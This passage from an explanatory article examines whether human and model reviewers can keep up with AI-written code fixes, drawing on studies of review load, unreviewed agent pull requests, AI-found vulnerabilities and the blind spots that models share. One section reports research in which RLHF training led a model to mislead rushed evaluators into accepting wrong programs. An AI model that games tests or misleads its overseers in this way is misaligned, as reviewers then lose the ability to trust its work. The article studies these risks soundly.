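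| Wrong fixes accepted | 12 | 25 |
| Correct fixes accepted | 60 | 950 |
| Wrong share of accepted fixes | 16.7% | 2.6% |

An accepted fix is now much more likely to be right, yet the number of wrong ones has doubled. Out of N fixes, with q again the share that are wrong and H the share of those rejected, the number of wrong fixes accepted is

$$N\,q\,(1-H)$$

To keep it at 12, reviewers would have to catch 76% of the wrong fixes, which is more than they caught when the faults were easier to see.

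Each review is also less likely to catch a wrong fix. Before, the team caught 28 wrong fixes in 100 reviews, or more than one in four. Afterwards it catches 25 in 1,000, or one in 40.

For ordinary bugs, 950 good fixes usually outweigh 25 bad ones, but the number of bad fixes matters more for vulnerabilities because an attacker may need only one way in. A fix that only fails to remove a vulnerability leaves the program about as exposed as before, although the team may stop looking for the problem, so it does less harm than a fix that adds a new vulnerability.

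### Twice the load on each reviewer

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. (That figure covers the 564 developers with at least three active months.)

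The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later. The share that a human approved without commenting stayed at about half.

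If these percentages cover the same months as the growth in volume, this is what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human-written comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

So the reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

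Despite this, quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These measures can miss subtly wrong fixes because developers only reverse a change when someone notices the fault. He et al. take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out hidden defects. The company also gave developers unlimited AI tools and had many new repositories, so few other companies are likely to have seen as much growth.

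AI use raised output by similar amounts among junior, senior and staff engineers. The paper doesn't report whether seniors were more likely than juniors to comment before approving, which would have shown whose attention declined first.

### How many agent pull requests does anyone review?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and found no recorded review for 61.38% of them.

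| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
| By AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| By people and AI | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |

The last group makes up 31.09% of the reviewed pull requests, as the paper's table correctly shows. The text gives 40.34%, which would bring the three groups to more than 109%, probably because the count of 4,034 was miswritten as a percentage.

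People left a visible trace on only about 16% of these pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, but a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything. At He's company, people silently approved about half of all pull requests, so the share reviewed here could be much higher than 16%.

The figure is also low for code written by people. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers left a trace on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. About a quarter of their comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something.

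Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. This doesn't fit easily with the rising approval among repeat reviewers that Yu and colleagues reported, but both could be true if people are reviewing more pull requests and reading each one less closely.

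The result also depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts, and less otherwise.

According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If this holds generally, changes by the contributors who know the project least are getting the least expert review, unless those contributors mostly take on easy tasks.

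*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, and suggested that reviewers engage more with the agents' work. But Duma and colleagues found that AI wrote about 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, so the number of comments is a poor measure of human attention.

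*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, counted only human comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. AI-written pull requests were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific users of AI may account for much of the gap.

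### Vulnerability reports arrive faster than repairs

In security work, vulnerability reports can outpace repairs. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by Tuskira, a security vendor, of vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software. Outside firms had checked a subset and judged 90.8% of those to be real. Anthropic reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers in about nine weeks, or about 25 a day, while credited repairs came at about one and a half a day.

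Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives the same total across 281 projects and reports that maintainers had patched 97. At one and a half repairs a day, the remaining 1,499 would take about 1,000 days. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the reports were only days or weeks old and some maintainers ship fixes without announcing them. Tuskira also sells help with this problem.

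Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an account from inside OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, says that reports and enquiries rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70. The project received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 of which led to a published vulnerability. An expert still had to read the rest, and it is often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited than to show that it can.

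Better models have changed the problem but haven't solved it. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that maintainers used to struggle with worthless AI reports, but since spring 2026 they have had too many valid ones.

One response is to filter reports before they reach maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Another response is to ask people who report a flaw to send a patch too. Linux kernel creator Linus Torvalds does this in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

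A maintainer who receives a patch doesn't have to write one, but still has to check it. In 1Password's tests on hard vulnerabilities, about half of the models' patches left the vulnerability in place, so maintainers couldn't safely merge them unread. These figures all count reports and repairs, not AI-written fixes waiting for review, so it's unclear how much of the backlog comes from slow reviewing and how much from slow investigation.

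### Are rare faults easier to miss?

In many visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

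Wolfe and colleagues later traced most of the effect to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. In the terms used for patches, caution falls while discrimination stays about the same. Under the bell-curve model, that can even be the sensible response. If accepting a wrong patch is k times as costly as rejecting a correct one, the threshold that keeps the total cost lowest is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-q}{k\,q}$$

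As wrong patches become rarer, q falls and the best c rises, so the reviewer should lean further towards accepting. Here is what a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 would do:

| Wrong patches | Cost of a miss (k) | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 68% | 15% |
| 5% | 1 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 10 | 63% | 12% |

The reviewer in the second row is as able as the one in the first and makes the fewest possible mistakes overall, but catches hardly any wrong patches. Telling reviewers how much more harm a missed vulnerability does than a wrongly rejected fix could therefore matter as much as training them. Rejecting 12% of the correct patches would also create a lot of extra work.

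No published experiment appears to have varied the share of wrong patches and measured how many of them reviewers missed, so the effect remains unproven in code review. It may be weaker there than in picture searches, which take seconds, because a careful reviewer traces code and tries inputs. It could also be stronger, since a reviewer who expects a patch to be fine may never think of a counterexample.

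If the effect does carry over, experiments overstate how well reviewers perform at work, because errors are more common in the experiments than in most real review queues. Half of the assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and all the code in Braz and colleagues' experiment was vulnerable.

Airports deal with this partly by inserting fake threats into baggage scans. A team could do the same by mixing known wrong patches into its review queue. Adding 50 of them to the 1,000 fixes in the earlier example would raise the share of wrong patches from 5% to about 9.5%. Reviewers would find out when they missed a planted one, but they would also have 50 more patches to read.

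### Do better models make mistakes that are harder to see?

Training a model to give answers that look right can make its errors harder to detect. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for answers that people approve of. In the programming part of the study, the reward came from simple tests that stood in for a rushed evaluator.

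People had a few minutes to judge each program. They accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often after the model was trained, although it hadn't become better at the task. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for, and its programs were harder to read.

That study used models that are now old, gave evaluators little time, and tested short programming problems instead of patches to real projects. No repeat with 2026 models appears to be available. The mechanism could still operate, because developers of coding agents continue to select for patches that pass tests. Even without it, once a model stops making obvious mistakes, a larger proportion of its remaining mistakes will be subtle.

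For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where most of the authors work. In the survey, which ran in July and August 2026, 40% of those who answered the relevant question said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 26% said less often.

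One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after someone had added the change to the code. However, the survey answers don't include faults that nobody noticed, and only about 9% of the people contacted took part.

Experienced reviewers have also used their knowledge of colleagues' strengths to help decide where to look, but that knowledge helps less when an agent has written the code. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when they knew the author usually wrote working code, but now feels that every pull request needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

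### Can models review the fixes instead?

OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). CriticGPT caught more of the bugs that people had deliberately inserted than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

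*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) used current models and patches that were closer to the difficult cases. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed the same 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but by the study's corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The models could read the repository and run their own tests. The researchers set them to low, medium or high effort, which affects how much a model thinks and checks before it answers.

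| | Wrong patches accepted (low, medium, high) | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37, 26, 25 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36, 33, 27 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43, 35, 28 | 2, 7, 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst accepted 78%. False alarms ranged from 6% to 20%. All three models caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low, although the difference for Sonnet was not significant by the study's threshold. For Opus, most of the improvement came between low and medium effort.

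Opus at high effort had a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about +0.7, so it could tell correct patches from wrong ones reasonably well but leaned strongly towards accepting them. At low effort its d′ was about 1.1. That is higher than the 0.54 of the students in Amsterdam, but the two studies used different patches and labels, so this doesn't show that Opus is the better reviewer.

The labels are also open to dispute. Shen and colleagues called a patch wrong mainly when it failed stricter tests that other researchers had derived from the official fix. After collecting the reviews, they rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. For 32 of the remaining 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches (35%), but high effort no longer had a statistically significant advantage over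 low effort for any model.

Claude Opus 5.5 decided which behaviour the bug reports required, wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. Claude models classified the reviewers' reasons, and nobody checked those classifications by hand. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has a model review every change, and Zhang is at the same company. Their results are not favourable to such tools, and they have published most of their data.

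This study can't show whether models can review security fixes, because the models were instructed to treat security remarks as feedback rather than as grounds for rejecting a patch. Shen and colleagues cite another study in which a model tried to detect deliberately deceptive security patches and was right only 55.4% of the time on average.

When wrong fixes are rare, most of a model reviewer's rejections can be mistakes even if it rarely rejects a correct fix. In the example with 1,000 fixes, Opus at medium effort would reject about 26 of the 50 wrong ones and 54 of the 950 correct ones, if its rates stayed the same. Two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes, and someone would have to separate them from the valid ones. The model's reviews would cost only about $95.

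Newman and colleagues found no sign that AI review had solved the review volume problem. Developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it. Most respondents still said it had made their reviews better and faster.

### Why do shared blind spots matter?

Pairing a person with a model helps more if they miss different wrong fixes, as with a specialist and a maintainer. In the 1,000-fix example, people miss 25 of the 50 wrong fixes. If Opus catches 53% of wrong fixes and its misses are unrelated to people's, about 12 remain undetected, the same number as before the models improved. If it catches mostly the same ones people do, about 24 remain. None of the studies described here had people and current models review the same patches, so nobody knows which figure is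 closer.

The problem may be worse when one model writes the fix and a similar model checks it. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions and asked models to review them without a specification, meaning a statement of what the code should do. Claude caught all five textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error, every time. Zietsman then tested bugs that break rules from particular industries, with five reviews of each bug by each model:

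| Rule the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI's Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex come from different companies but caught and missed the same bugs, so using both would have caught nothing extra. In the fuel rule, the code had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude's five reviews all described the swapped values as correct. Adding Gemini would have helped with that bug.

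All four models missed the medical rule, which says that codes for external causes, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. The function looked like good code, so neither a model nor a skilled programmer would have any reason to object without knowing the rule.

Executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run as tests, caught all the bugs. But Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were, so the result shows what a good specification can do but isn't a fair comparison. The experiments were also small, and because every function was wrong, they can't show how often the models would have flagged correct code.

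A model may also miss errors in a patch because it remembers the official fix. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official fixes from the bug reports alone, and it reproduced every new line for 38 of 67 bugs. When reviewing at high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fixes it fully remembered, compared with 31% for those it remembered only in part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, although the fully remembered bugs could also have been harder to review.

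### What would people still contribute?

If models get better at finding general programming mistakes, people's most valuable contribution will be knowledge that isn't in the code or the models' training. A medical coder could supply the rule about diagnoses, and a maintainer could explain that every change to a bank balance must go through `ledger.post`, even if neither is the best programmer on the team.

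People may also be needed to decide whether a fault matters. The Claude models accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews, and in 111 of those they described the defect that made it wrong. They may have judged that the bug report didn't require the behaviour that the patch got wrong. A maintainer who knew what users relied on could quickly decide whether the defect mattered, but only by reading the comments on a patch that the model had accepted.

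An expert who writes such knowledge down as tests or specifications can check thousands of later fixes without reading them all. This works only for cases the expert thinks of, so security specialists would still need to think up attacks, even if they spent less time reading patches.

Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that review is already moving in this direction. Of the respondents, 71% agreed that their reviews now focus more on matters such as design and intent, but 62% also agreed that reviewing feels less like a chance to mentor authors. Junior developers learn partly from seniors' comments on their code, so a team that hands most reviewing to models may find it harder to train the experts it still needs.
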